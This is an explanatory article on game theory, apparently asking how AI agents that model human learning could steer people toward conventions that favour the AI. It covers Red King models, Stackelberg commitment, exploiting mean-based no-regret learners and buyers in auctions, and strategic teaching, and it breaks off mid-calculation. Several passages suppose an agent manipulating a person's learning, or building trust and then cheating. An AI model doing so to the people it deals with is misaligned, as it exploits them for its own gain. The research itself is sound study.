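# How AI agents that model human learning can steer people toward conventions that favour the AI

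## Why does the slower partner usually get the better convention?

In game theory, a convention is one of several stable ways of playing a repeated game. It lasts because each side expects the other to keep to it and would do worse by breaking it alone. Some conventions suit everyone equally, such as which side of the road people drive on. Others divide something, such as the housework between two flatmates. Any of several divisions could last once both flatmates were used to it, but they would rank the divisions differently.

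AI agents, programs that choose actions on their own in pursuit of a goal, now deal with people repeatedly, for instance when they negotiate a price or share a road with human drivers. Conventions can form in these dealings too. An agent's designers may give it a model of how people learn, which lets it predict how someone's behaviour will change after a given run of results. The agent may also adapt to a person far faster than the person adapts to it. But research that began in evolutionary biology suggests that when two sides adapt to each other at different speeds, the slower side often gets the better terms. Biologists and philosophers call this the Red King effect.

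### A game with three conventions

As the philosopher Cailin O'Connor explains in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, John Nash introduced an influential model of bargaining in 1950. In this "demand game" two players each claim a share of a fixed sum. If the claims fit within the sum, each player gets its claim. If they do not, both get nothing. Suppose that the sum is 10 and that each player can claim 4, 5 or 6. Player A's payoff stands first in each cell:

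| | B claims 4 | B claims 5 | B claims 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A claims 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **A claims 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A claims 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the claim that earns it the most, given what the other player claims or is likely to claim. The best response to 4 is 6, the best response to 5 is 5, and the best response to 6 is 4. Both players make a best response in three cells: 4–6, 5–5 and 6–4. The claims in each of these cells add up to the whole sum, so a player who lowers its claim earns less, and a player who raises it gets nothing. These cells are the game's three conventions, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach.

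A player can settle which convention is adopted by committing, which means fixing its strategy in advance when the other side knows that it will not change. If A commits to claiming 6, B can have 4 or nothing, so B takes 4. A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy to which the other side best-responds. The strategy may involve chance, such as a coin flip between two claims. The term is named after an economist who studied markets in which one firm leads and others follow. In the demand game, committing to 6 earns 6 and no cell of the table gives a player more, so the Stackelberg value is 6 for each player, but they cannot both get it.

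*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) retells an example from Thomas Schelling's work on conflict. Two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. One visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other swerves. The trick works because the second driver can still adapt and can see that the first cannot.

### How slowness stands in for commitment

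A player who changes more slowly than its partner can get the effect of a commitment without deliberately making one. In this literature, a learner is a player who adjusts its behaviour to past results by some rule. Suppose Ana and Ben play the demand game repeatedly, and each makes the claim that would have done best against the other's most recent claim. Ana revises her claim after every round, and Ben revises his after every tenth round. Both start by claiming 6.

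In the first round the claims add up to 12 and both players get nothing. Ana looks at Ben's 6 and drops to 4. For the next nine rounds she earns 4 and he earns 6. When Ben's turn to revise comes, he looks at Ana's last claim of 4, and the best response is the 6 he is already claiming. He has no reason to change his claim, then or at any later revision. Ana has none either, because any higher claim would get her nothing as long as he keeps claiming 6. After ten rounds Ben has 54 and Ana has 36.

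If Ben had revised as often as Ana, they would both have dropped to 4 in the second round, gone back up to 6 in the third, and kept alternating without ever reaching a convention. Because Ben revises less often, they settle on a convention that favours him.

Ben would have got the poor terms if he had started at 4, because Ana would have gone to 6 or stayed there. His slowness turns his opening claim into the convention, whether or not that claim favours him. Slowness usually helps because the payoffs give the faster learner a reason to back down first. Against a partner who is equally likely to claim 4, 5 or 6, a claim of 4 always earns 4. A claim of 5 succeeds two times in three and earns 3.33 on average, and a claim of 6 succeeds one time in three and earns 2 on average. A quick learner who faces an unsettled partner therefore moves to 4 first. The slow partner, whose habits have hardly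 changed by then, now meets 4 nearly every time, so its best claim becomes 6.

*A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) models hosts and the much faster-evolving organisms that live with them. If the difference in speed is large enough, the populations end up where they would in a game in which the host commits to a move first and its partners reply. Damore and Gore found that moving first helps the host when both species gain from the relationship. It hurts the host when one side's gain is the other's loss, because it then only gives the opponent something to exploit.

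### The Red King models

*The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) concluded that in mutualisms, relationships from which both species benefit, the slowly evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share. Biologists had long assumed that fast evolution is an advantage, because a prey species that stops adapting gets eaten. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In mutualisms, however, "species that evolve fast give in more to pressure," Carl Bergstrom said in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002). His example was ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for food. If some ants leave to look for a better deal, the caterpillars evolve to offer more food, whereas ants that stay evolve to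 accept less.

The model itself is small. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate it with two strategies, generous and selfish. Two generous partners get 1.5 each. If only one is generous, it gets 1 and the selfish partner gets 2. Two selfish partners get nothing. As in the demand game, each species would like to be the selfish one, and each does better to give way than to clash. In both species the share of generous members, x, changes by a standard equation of evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation:

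dx/dt = r · x · (f − f̄)

Here f is the average payoff of the generous members, f̄ is the average payoff of their whole species, and r is how fast the species evolves. A strategy becomes more common when its payoff is above the species' average.

With these payoffs, selfishness earns more than generosity only when more than two-thirds of the other species are generous. Suppose both species start half generous and half selfish. Generous members then earn 1.25 on average and selfish ones earn 1, so generosity spreads in both. The fast species is the first to become more than two-thirds generous. Selfishness then earns more in the slow species, so generosity then declines there until the slow species is entirely selfish, while the fast species becomes entirely generous.

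If both species start more than two-thirds generous, the fast one benefits by the same reasoning, because it becomes selfish first and the slow one gives way. If one species starts above the mark and the other below it, speed does not matter. Gokhale and Traulsen point out that the size of the effect depends on how many starting points fall into each of these regions. With the mark at two-thirds, both species are below it in four-ninths of all starting points and above it in only one-ninth. So the slow species can get its preferred outcome from at most two-thirds of the starting points, however large the difference in speed, compared with half when the speeds are equal.

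O'Connor credits the philosopher Justin Bruner with applying the idea to human groups. Members of a minority often meet members of the majority, but members of the majority rarely meet members of the minority. The minority therefore gets more practice at dealing with the other group, adapts faster, and learns to ask for less. Nobody in the model is prejudiced, and the two groups have the same skills and preferences. O'Connor also simulated the demand game with claims of 4, 5 and 6, letting one population adapt up to ten times as fast as the other. Over 10,000 runs, the slower population was more likely to end up claiming 6 and less likely to end up claiming 4. She then replaced the evolving populations with a small number of individual agents who remember their last few encounters and choose the best response to them. In some versions, the larger group was nearly certain to get the larger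 share, so the ceiling in the biological model does not apply generally.

Differences in memory and stakes, as well as group size, can make one group adapt faster than another. The economist Peyton Young proved, as O'Connor recounts, that in a related model the group with the shorter memory gets worse terms in the long run, because people who remember less react more readily to the other side's mistakes. In the model of *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025), senior researchers who are expected to contribute more also lose more when a collaboration falls through, so they adapt faster and can end up with an authorship norm under which they give up first place on the paper. Most of this evidence comes from models, although *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, an experiment with 112 people, reported suggestive results in line with Bruner's prediction.

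The advantage depends on the payoffs and on where the two sides start. O'Connor found that it reverses in the three-claim game when the low claim is worth less than 3, because the payoff from backing down is then too low for quick learners to do it first. The advantage grows when the slow side starts out aggressive. In a version with claims of 3, 5 and 7, a majority of 90% ended up claiming 7 in about 20% of runs when first claims were random, and in about 85% when agents started with high claims against strangers from the other group. The advantage also need not last. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) modelled rare mutations that occasionally knock two species out of one convention and into another. Over long periods, many of the short-run advantages disappeared or changed sides.

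Where the advantage holds, a slow side can sometimes do better than it would by making a fixed claim. Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, let a slow host make its help depend on the help it received. In their worked example, each unit of help lowered the giver's payoff by 1 and raised the receiver's by 4. A fast partner will then help as much as it can as long as the host returns slightly more than a quarter of what it gets. The host does best by returning just that much, which leaves it with about 3.75 out of a possible 4 and its partner with almost nothing. Frean and Abraham call this host a miser. In their simulations, mutation and selection alone brought hosts to the miser's policy, and the partners' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. Their game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side is always tempted to stop helping,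 and not a contest between conventions, but it shows how far a slow side can push a partner that only adapts.

### Speed and foresight

"Fast" can refer to more than one ability, and the Red King models concern only one of them.

In these models, a partner's speed is how quickly its strategy changes, not how many moves it makes in a given time. A program that submitted a thousand claims a second, every one of them for 6, would be the slowest partner possible because its strategy would never change.

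Speed of changing strategy is how soon a player's behaviour responds to its results. It is the r in the replicator equation, and a player who revises every round is faster in this sense than one who revises every tenth. Ana loses her share because of this kind of speed, but even this kind does not always hurt. *Learning, evolution and population dynamics* (2010) describes a population that adapts quickly while the other side is still making offers at random. The fast population settles first, on a value that suits it, so the other side has to accept that value if it adapts at all.

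Neither Ana nor Ben has foresight about the partner's learning, which is the ability to predict how one's behaviour now will affect the partner's behaviour later. Ana drops to 4 because it is the best reply to what Ben has just done, and she never considers what he would do if she acted differently.

Suppose Ana did, and that she knew Ben's rule. She could claim 4 through the ninth round and 6 in the tenth. Both players would get nothing in the tenth round, but that is the round Ben looks at when he revises, so he would drop to 4 and stay there if Ana kept claiming 6. Neither player's learning speed has changed. Ana gets the better convention because she chose one claim for its effect on what Ben would do next. Few people learn by such a crude rule, and with a partner who had a longer memory, she would get nothing for more rounds before he changed his claim.

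A player like this second Ana is a steering agent, which picks its actions for their effect on the learner's later behaviour. Steering can be benign, as in medicine. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* treats the physician as a rational leader and the cancer cells as followers that adapt to treatment without reasoning about it, so the physician can anticipate and steer their evolution. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* calls a leader naive if it ignores how the followers will evolve, and notes that in practice such a leader often applies the strongest measure available and keeps to it. Ben, with his unchanging 6, resembles the naive leader, and he gets good terms only because Ana adapts to him.

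The slower partner's advantage therefore depends on the assumption that the faster partner reacts without foreseeing how the slower one will respond. That assumption is reasonable for ants and caterpillars, but much less obviously so for an AI agent with a model of human learning, which could combine Ana's speed with the foresight she lacked at first.

Can such an agent reverse the advantage and bring people to conventions that favour it? The answer involves three separate claims. The first is that an agent can lead a learner to a convention that the agent chooses. The second, which is stronger, is that the agent can earn more from the learner than it would by openly committing to a strategy (its Stackelberg value). The third is that agents have done either of these things to real people, which theorems about idealised learners cannot establish.

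## How can a player earn more than its Stackelberg value from a partner who learns?

Ana got Ben to give way by sacrificing the tenth round, and she earned 6 per round from then on. That is only her Stackelberg value, which she could have earned from the start by openly committing to 6. Her example shows that a player can steer a learner, but not that steering earns more than commitment.

In some games, a steering agent can earn more than its Stackelberg value from a partner who learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows when this agent, which the paper calls the optimizer, can do so over a long repeated game. The answer depends on how the partner learns, specifically on which of its own mistakes the partner's learning rule would correct.

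### Regret and swap regret

Computer scientists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by playing one single action throughout. Write r_t(b) for the payoff that action b would have brought the learner in round t, and b_t for the action it actually played. Summing over all T rounds,

regret = max over b of Σ r_t(b) − Σ r_t(b_t)

In the demand game with claims of 4, 5 and 6, suppose Ben claims 6 for five rounds and then 4 for five rounds. Ana would earn 40 by claiming 4 in every round, 25 by always claiming 5, and 30 by always claiming 6. If she always claims 5, her regret is 40 − 25 = 15.

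A no-regret learner is one whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the other side does. The learner can still have some regret in total, but the average per round keeps falling as the game goes on. For example, a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds is 0.01 per round.

Swap regret is a stricter test. Let π be a rule that names a replacement for each action, possibly the action itself. The learner asks how much it would have gained by applying the best such rule to everything it did:

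swap regret = max over π of Σ [r_t(π(b_t)) − r_t(b_t)]

Suppose Ana claims 4 in the first five rounds and 5 in the last five. She earns 45, which is 5 more than the best single claim would have earned, so her regret is −5. But whenever she claimed 5, Ben was claiming 4 and she could have had 6. Replacing every 5 with a 6 would have earned her 5 more, so her swap regret is 5.

A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It is also a no-regret learner, because the rules used to calculate swap regret include "replace everything with 4".

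### Mean-based learners

Regret describes how well a learner has done, but a steering agent needs to know what the learner will do next. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, introduced a class of learners for which this is easy to predict. A mean-based learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and rarely plays an action whose total is clearly behind. Formally, let

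σ_t(b) = r_1(b) + r_2(b) + … + r_{t−1}(b)

The learner is γ-mean-based if it plays action b in round t with probability at most γ whenever σ_t(b) < σ_t(b′) − γT for some other action b′. It is mean-based if γ shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

After the ten rounds above, Ana's totals are 40 for claiming 4, 25 for claiming 5 and 30 for claiming 6. If she chooses the claim with the highest total, she claims 4 in round 11, even though Ben has claimed 4 for the last five rounds and she could get 6. He would have to keep claiming 4 for another five rounds before her total for 6 equalled her total for 4.

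Braverman and colleagues showed that common versions of three standard algorithms are mean-based:

- Multiplicative weights plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.01, an action that is 1,000 points behind the leader is about 22,000 times less likely than the leader.
- EXP3 does much the same for a learner who sees only the payoff of the action it played. It estimates the other totals, and it sometimes tries an action at random to keep the estimates honest.
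- Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds a random amount to each total and plays whichever action then comes out highest.

Durmann and Kleber (2026) explain in *Mean-Based Algorithms* that neither being mean-based nor having no regret guarantees the other. They describe two actions that take turns to pay, timed so that the action with the higher total so far always pays nothing in the next round. A learner who always chooses that action earns nothing from the second round on, while either action alone would have paid in about half the rounds. With suitable settings, however, EXP3 has both properties. Learners with both properties are the interesting ones here because they meet the usual standard for a good learner.

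### When commitment is already the best plan

Deng and colleagues first showed that an agent can secure almost its full Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round for long enough. Suppose that Ben always claims 6 and Ana is a no-regret learner. She loses 4 in every round in which she claims anything but 4, so if her regret after 10,000 rounds is 100, she can have done so in at most 25 of them.

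In other games, the learner's best response to the Stackelberg strategy may tie with another action that is worse for the agent. The agent then gives up a little of its payoff by shifting its strategy slightly, so that the response it wants becomes strictly the best for the learner. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions would always match or beat, because otherwise the agent might be unable to break the tie.

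An agent can earn its Stackelberg value without a model of how its partner learns. It only needs to know which strategy to commit to, because the learner will adapt to it, as Ana did to the stubborn Ben, who got 6. Predicting how the partner will learn is useful only if the agent can earn more than its Stackelberg value, and Deng and colleagues found three conditions under which it cannot.

In a constant-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. A no-regret learner earns almost as much as its best single action would have earned against the agent's overall mixture of moves, so the agent can earn no more than its Stackelberg value.

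The agent also gains nothing from steering if the learner has no swap regret. We can show this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the group where the learner played some action b, the agent's average play is a mixed strategy. If b were clearly not a best response to that strategy, the learner could have gained by replacing b with a better action throughout the group, so it would have swap regret. So b must be a best response unless the group is too small to matter much. The agent therefore earns no more per round in any large group than it would by committing to that group's average strategy, and by definition no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

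This limit applies in the long run. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the agent's average payoff can take a very long time to fall to the Stackelberg value. An agent might therefore still profit from steering its partner in a short relationship.

A learner with only two actions is also safe, because having no regret is then equivalent to having no swap regret. The learner could replace its first action with its second, replace its second with its first, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two replacements, and a no-regret learner gains almost nothing from either replacement.

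### Top, then Bottom

With three actions, a mean-based learner is no longer safe. Deng and colleagues proved this with a game in which the agent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. The agent's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the original game, a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer takes the place of the 0.01.

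The agent gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but it cannot profit by committing to a strategy in advance. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the agent loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its gains when the learner plays Right are no larger than its losses, and the other columns never give it more than 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

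Now let the game last 1,000 rounds, and let the agent play Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the last 500. Suppose that the learner always plays the action with the highest total, starts with Left, and switches as soon as another action draws level. Its totals develop like this:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
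| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | (the game is over) |

In the first half the learner plays Left, and neither side earns much. When the agent switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now be the better choice, but its total is almost 500 below zero and climbs back to zero only in the last round. So the agent plays Bottom against Right for 495 rounds, earning 2 each time. It ends with 990, or 0.99 per round over the whole game, whose Stackelberg value is 0. Deng and colleagues proved that the same plan works against every mean-based learner, and that the agent's average approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

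The learner gains 5 from Left in the first half, loses 5 in the five rounds after the change, and gets nothing from Right, so it ends with 0. Playing Left in every round would have earned it −495, and playing only Mid or only Right would have earned it 0. Its regret is therefore 0. Its swap regret is 495, about half the number of rounds, because Mid would have earned it 1 in each of the 495 rounds when it played Right.

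The mistake does not count as regret because regret is measured over the whole game, and Mid's losses in the first half would have cancelled its gains in the second. A learner would detect the mistake only if it compared Mid with Right on just the rounds in which it played Right.

The learner's slowness makes this possible. If it had answered only the agent's latest move, as Ana did at first, it would have switched to Mid in round 502, and the agent would have lost 2 per round. But its totals cover the entire past, so the longer the game has gone on, the longer it takes to switch. In the Red King models, slowness usually helps the slow player, because its partner merely adapts to it. Here the agent plans around the learner's slowness and profits from its outdated habit for 495 rounds.

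The agent cannot keep this up indefinitely. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the learner would switch to Mid. If it returned to Top, it would lose 2 per round for as long as the learner kept playing Right. The plan works only if the agent knows roughly how long the game will last.

### Is the learner exploited?

Durmann and Kleber revisited this example to measure a mean-based learner's regret. They found that the learner ends with at most a small loss compared with always playing its best single action, and that this loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They conclude that such learners are better described as predictable than exploitable. They add that predictability may not even hurt them, since other work has found games in which the learner benefits along with the agent.

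The learner would also have earned 0 if the agent had committed to an even mixture of Top and Bottom, so the agent's 990 was not taken from the learner. But the learner could have earned 495 more by answering Bottom with Mid. Its no-regret guarantee did not prevent this mistake, because a learner can have no regret even if it plays the wrong action for half of a game.

When the learner plays Right, the agent earns twice what the learner gives up by not playing Mid. If the agent plays Bottom, Mid would earn the learner 1 more than Right, and the agent gets 2. If the agent plays Top, Mid would earn the learner 1 less than Right, and the agent gets −2. A learner who best-responds to a commitment never gives anything up, so the agent can profit from Right only if the learner makes mistakes.

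Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this idea in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. For a learning algorithm that has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, they construct a game in which the agent can reproduce that sequence and receives, in each cell, half of what the learner would have gained there from the best swap. The agent earns R/2 in total by playing the sequence but nothing by committing to a fixed strategy, because a learner who best-responds has nothing to gain from swapping.

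This result and that of Deng and colleagues together show that a learner keeps every agent from earning more than its Stackelberg value in every ordinary two-player game if and only if the learner has no swap regret. But Mansour and colleagues tailor the game to the learner's weakness, so we can't infer from their theorem how often an agent would gain from steering in the games people actually play.

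What an agent can get from a learner who ends up without regret is also limited, to about 1 per round in the Top–Bottom game. If the agent plays Bottom much more than half the time, Mid's total ends well above zero. The learner can then avoid regret only by playing Mid often enough to earn something similar, and the agent loses 2 each time it does. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows how to calculate such a limit with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It also shows that in some games no plan reaches the limit against a mean-based learner.

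### Pushing the learner's totals about

A mean-based learner chooses its actions based on its totals, so an agent who knows the totals can predict what it will do. Deng and colleagues therefore treat the list of totals as the learner's state, a point in a space with one dimension for each of the learner's actions. The point starts at the origin, where every total is zero. In the Top–Bottom game, with the totals in the order Left, Mid, Right, each round of Top moves the point by (0.01, −1, 0) and each round of Bottom moves it by (−1, 1, 0).

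The space has three regions, one for each action that can have the highest total, and the learner plays the action whose region contains the point. The agent must choose a path for the point. Each step shifts the point, and what the agent earns on that step depends on its own move and the region.

This picture shows why a changing plan can beat a fixed one. If the agent plays the same mixed strategy in every round, the point moves away from the origin in a nearly straight line. The regions are cones with their tips at the origin, so a straight line from the origin stays in one region. The learner therefore gives the same best response throughout, and the agent earns at most its Stackelberg value.

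The path in the example bends when the agent switches from Top to Bottom. During the 500 rounds of Top, the point stays just inside Left's region but moves far from Mid's. After the switch, the point has to cross all of Right's region to reach Mid's, and the agent earns 2 for each step of the crossing. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) also describes the general pattern in terms of paths, where an agent may profit by deliberately passing through states that a commitment would never reach.

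The average payoff does not depend on the path's scale, so in a game twice as long the agent can follow the same path at twice the size. The agent can also choose the whole path in advance and follow it without watching the learner, because the same path works against every mean-based learner. Finding the best path is much harder, and Deng and colleagues left open how to do it.

### Selling to a no-regret buyer

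The idea of steering a no-regret learner goes back to Braverman and colleagues, who asked how a seller in an auction could take advantage of bidders who learn this way. Earlier research had found that advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning.

In their worked example, a seller offers one item per round to the same buyer. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and a dollar in the rest. The seller does not know the item's value in any given round. The best fixed price earns an average of 25 cents per round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

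Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds to anyone who makes the high bid, and charges that bidder a dollar for the last 600. The buyer is mean-based and keeps separate totals for each value of the item:

- When the item is worth a dollar, the buyer never loses by bidding high, so it always does.
- When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second. Its total for bidding high reaches zero only at the very end, so it buys throughout.
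- When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents each time in the first half and then loses 75 cents each time. Its total reaches zero after about 200 rounds of paying, and from then on it stops buying in such rounds.

The seller therefore collects a dollar in each of the 200 rounds after the change, and a dollar in half of the remaining 400. That makes $400, a third more than the best fixed price would earn. The buyer pays a dollar for something worth 25 or 50 cents to it because the high bid did so well in the free rounds. By the usual standard the buyer has no regret, since it did no worse than if it had never bid.

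The seller can earn even more by offering more bids, each with its own generous and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues proved that the seller's revenue can get arbitrarily close to the item's full value to the buyer, $600 in this example, and that the same auction works whatever the buyer's values are. They call this auction unnatural, and it depends on a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth.

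A buyer who never bids above its value is harder to exploit, but the seller can still beat the best fixed price. In the example, the seller can let a 50-cent bid win from the start and a 25-cent bid win only after the first third of the game. When the item is worth a dollar, the buyer learns to bid 50 cents and never switches, because its total gain from bidding 25 cents would not overtake its total gain from bidding 50 cents before the game ends. The seller makes $350.

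Braverman and colleagues argue that a sensible buyer could make this mistake, because it is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. When the price goes up, the buyer cannot tell whether it will stay high. They also designed a learning rule that limits the seller to what it could earn with the best fixed price, so not all no-regret learners have this weakness.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the main result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. This is harder for the seller, because it has to give the item to whoever values it most and so needs each buyer's bid to reveal its value. The seller runs an honest auction for a while, so that the revealing bids build up a good record, and then adds large surcharges for the winner. It ends up with almost all the available value, although Cai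 and colleagues call their auction fairly impractical.

### Private information and several learners

The buyer knows what the item is worth in each round, and the seller does not. Games in which a player has such private information are called Bayesian games, and the information is called the player's type. Most real bargaining is like this, since people rarely know exactly what the other side would accept.

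Mansour and colleagues showed that a steering agent can still secure the Stackelberg value of a Bayesian game by playing one fixed strategy. Holding the agent to that value is harder for the learner. Even when the learner takes the obvious approach of running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type, Mansour and colleagues found games in which the agent earns more than its Stackelberg value per round on average. They proved only the weaker limit that the agent earns no more than it would if it could see the learner's type and choose a commitment to suit it.

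The problem in the auction seems to be that the buyer learned separately for each type. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to stop buying after round 800, as it did when the item was worth 25 cents, but it never made that comparison. Mansour and colleagues therefore define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, which treats a complete plan, with one action for each type, as a single action and considers swaps between plans. A learner who keeps this measure low holds the agent to its Stackelberg value. But the number of plans grows very quickly, reaching 59,049 with only three actions and ten types.

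With several learners, the optimizer is not always guaranteed even its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) considers a case where the optimizer is a human and the learners are algorithms. In its first example, two learners each choose between two options, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The optimizer earns 1 if they match on the second option and 0 if they match on the first. Its Stackelberg value is 1, on the usual assumption that ties are broken in its favour. But if the learners start on the first option, they earn 1 in every round, so they have no regret and never switch, and the optimizer earns 0 in every round.

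The optimizer can fall short even of a less generous benchmark, the value it would get from the equilibrium that suits it least. In D'Andrea's second example, the two learners cycle through three combinations without regret, and the optimizer averages −1/3 per round, although every equilibrium between the learners would give it 0.

D'Andrea then proves that the optimizer can secure a lower benchmark if the learners have no internal regret, a close relative of swap regret that allows only one replacement at a time. The benchmark is what the optimizer would earn from the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player could gain by replacing one of its actions with another every time it would play that action. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) studies which patterns of joint play an optimizer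 can bring about in the same setting.

D'Andrea's two examples are extreme because the optimizer has only one action and so cannot influence the learners. An optimizer with more choices might have been able to move the learners away from their first option. But the learners adapt to each other as well as to the optimizer, and once they settle on their own convention, patience alone may not move them.

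## How much of this carries over to conventions?

In the Top–Bottom game, the agent can reach its favourite cell only while the learner is making a mistake. In a convention, by contrast, each side is making its best response to the other, so the agent's favourite outcome may be one the learner has no reason to leave. If so, the agent can gain nothing extra from the learner's mistakes.

### The ceiling in a simple convention game

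In the demand game with claims of 4, 5 and 6, the agent's Stackelberg value of 6 is also its largest possible payoff. Its average payoff cannot exceed 6 however it times its claims, so steering cannot get it more than open commitment would.

The same reasoning works for any game that meets one condition. Find the cell with the agent's highest payoff, and call the agent's action there a* and the learner's action b*. If b* is the learner's only best response to a*, the agent gets that payoff in every round by committing to a*. Writing V for the Stackelberg value and u for the agent's payoff,

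V = u(a*, b*) = the agent's largest payoff in the table

The agent therefore earns at most V in any round, and at most V × T over T rounds, however the learner learns. It cannot get the extra gain even from a mean-based learner with high swap regret, and this holds from the first round, not just in the long run.

A coordination game with two actions gives the same result. Suppose an AI agent and a person have to pick the same time for a regular meeting. The agent prefers the early slot and the person prefers the late one:

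| | Person picks early | Person picks late |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks early** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent picks late** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The agent's largest payoff is 2. If it commits to the early slot, the person does better by turning up early than by missing the meeting, so the agent's Stackelberg value is also 2. The agent therefore can't get more than its Stackelberg value against any learner. The theorem about learners with two actions gives the same limit, but only for no-regret learners.

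Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, makes a related point about games in which one outcome is best for both players. A player who already gets its maximum there has nothing to gain from changing what the other player learns. In a game of division, the two sides disagree about which outcome is best, so the agent may still have a reason to steer the other player toward its favourite convention, but it has no reason to aim for anything beyond that.

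The choice of convention is therefore what is at stake in these games. The claims add up to 10 in all three conventions of the demand game, so one side's gain from moving between them is the other's loss. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's best convention gives it 2,000 more than its worst. The learner can always secure 4 per round by claiming 4, but that minimum depends on the game. If the possible claims were 2, 5 and 8, it could secure only 2.

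The extra gain could return in more complex games, where the agent's favourite outcome is no longer stable. For example, the agent might be able to deliver less than it promised after agreeing on a split. It would then do best when the learner trusts it and it cheats, but a learner who expected this would act differently. If the learner can choose between trusting the agent, checking its work and refusing to deal with it, the two-action theorem does not apply either. The agent might then build a good record and exploit it later, as the seller did in the auction. Whether this would benefit the agent depends on the exact payoffs.

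Private information could have a similar effect. A person with a good offer from someone else will hold out for more than a person without one. If the agent cannot tell which kind of person it is facing, no single claim is best in every round, so the simple argument for the ceiling fails.

### What it costs to teach a new convention

Economists use the term strategic teaching for accepting losses now so that a learning partner comes to expect, and give way to, a chosen behaviour. Schipper illustrates it with a game that can represent two competing firms. Rowena chooses between a medium and a large output, and Colin between a small and a medium one. Rowena's profit stands first:

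| | Colin: small | Colin: medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: medium** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena: large** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Whatever Colin does, Rowena earns more from a medium output. If both firms learn their best responses, they both end up choosing medium and earn 13 each. But suppose Colin sees Rowena's output but not her profits. If she always chooses the large output, he learns that his best response is the small one, and she earns 15. Colin can't tell her apart from a firm with lower costs, for which the large output really is best.

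Schipper proves that such an opening is very common. He considers learning rules that ignore the other player's payoffs and that, when both players follow them, reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. In a pure equilibrium, each player takes a definite action that is a best response to the other's. In almost all games with a pure equilibrium, a teacher who faces such a learner can secure at least what it would earn by committing to its best single action. So for any such rule, there are some games with a pure equilibrium in which at least one player could do better by teaching than by following the rule.

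Rowena has to keep making her sacrifice. With Colin at the small output, she could earn 16 by switching to medium, but he would then learn to switch too. An agent loses less by teaching in a convention game, because its sacrifice ends. Once the learner claims 4, the agent's best response is to claim 6, so its only losses are those from before the learner gave way.

To quantify this, we need a learning rule. In *Whither Game Theory?*, Fudenberg and Levine (2016) describe one of the main ones, fictitious play, in which a player counts how often its partner has taken each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. They note that a clever opponent can exploit such a player, because it always responds to a given record in the same way. The calculations below assume this rule, but people may learn quite differently.

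Suppose that an AI agent and a learner have played 5–5 for 100 rounds, and that the agent then starts to claim 6 every time. Let q be the share of 6s in the learner's record of the agent's claims. The learner expects to earn:

- 4 by claiming 4, which fits with any claim the agent has made;
- 5 × (1 − q) by claiming 5, which fails whenever the agent claims 6;
- nothing by claiming 6, because the agent has never claimed 4.

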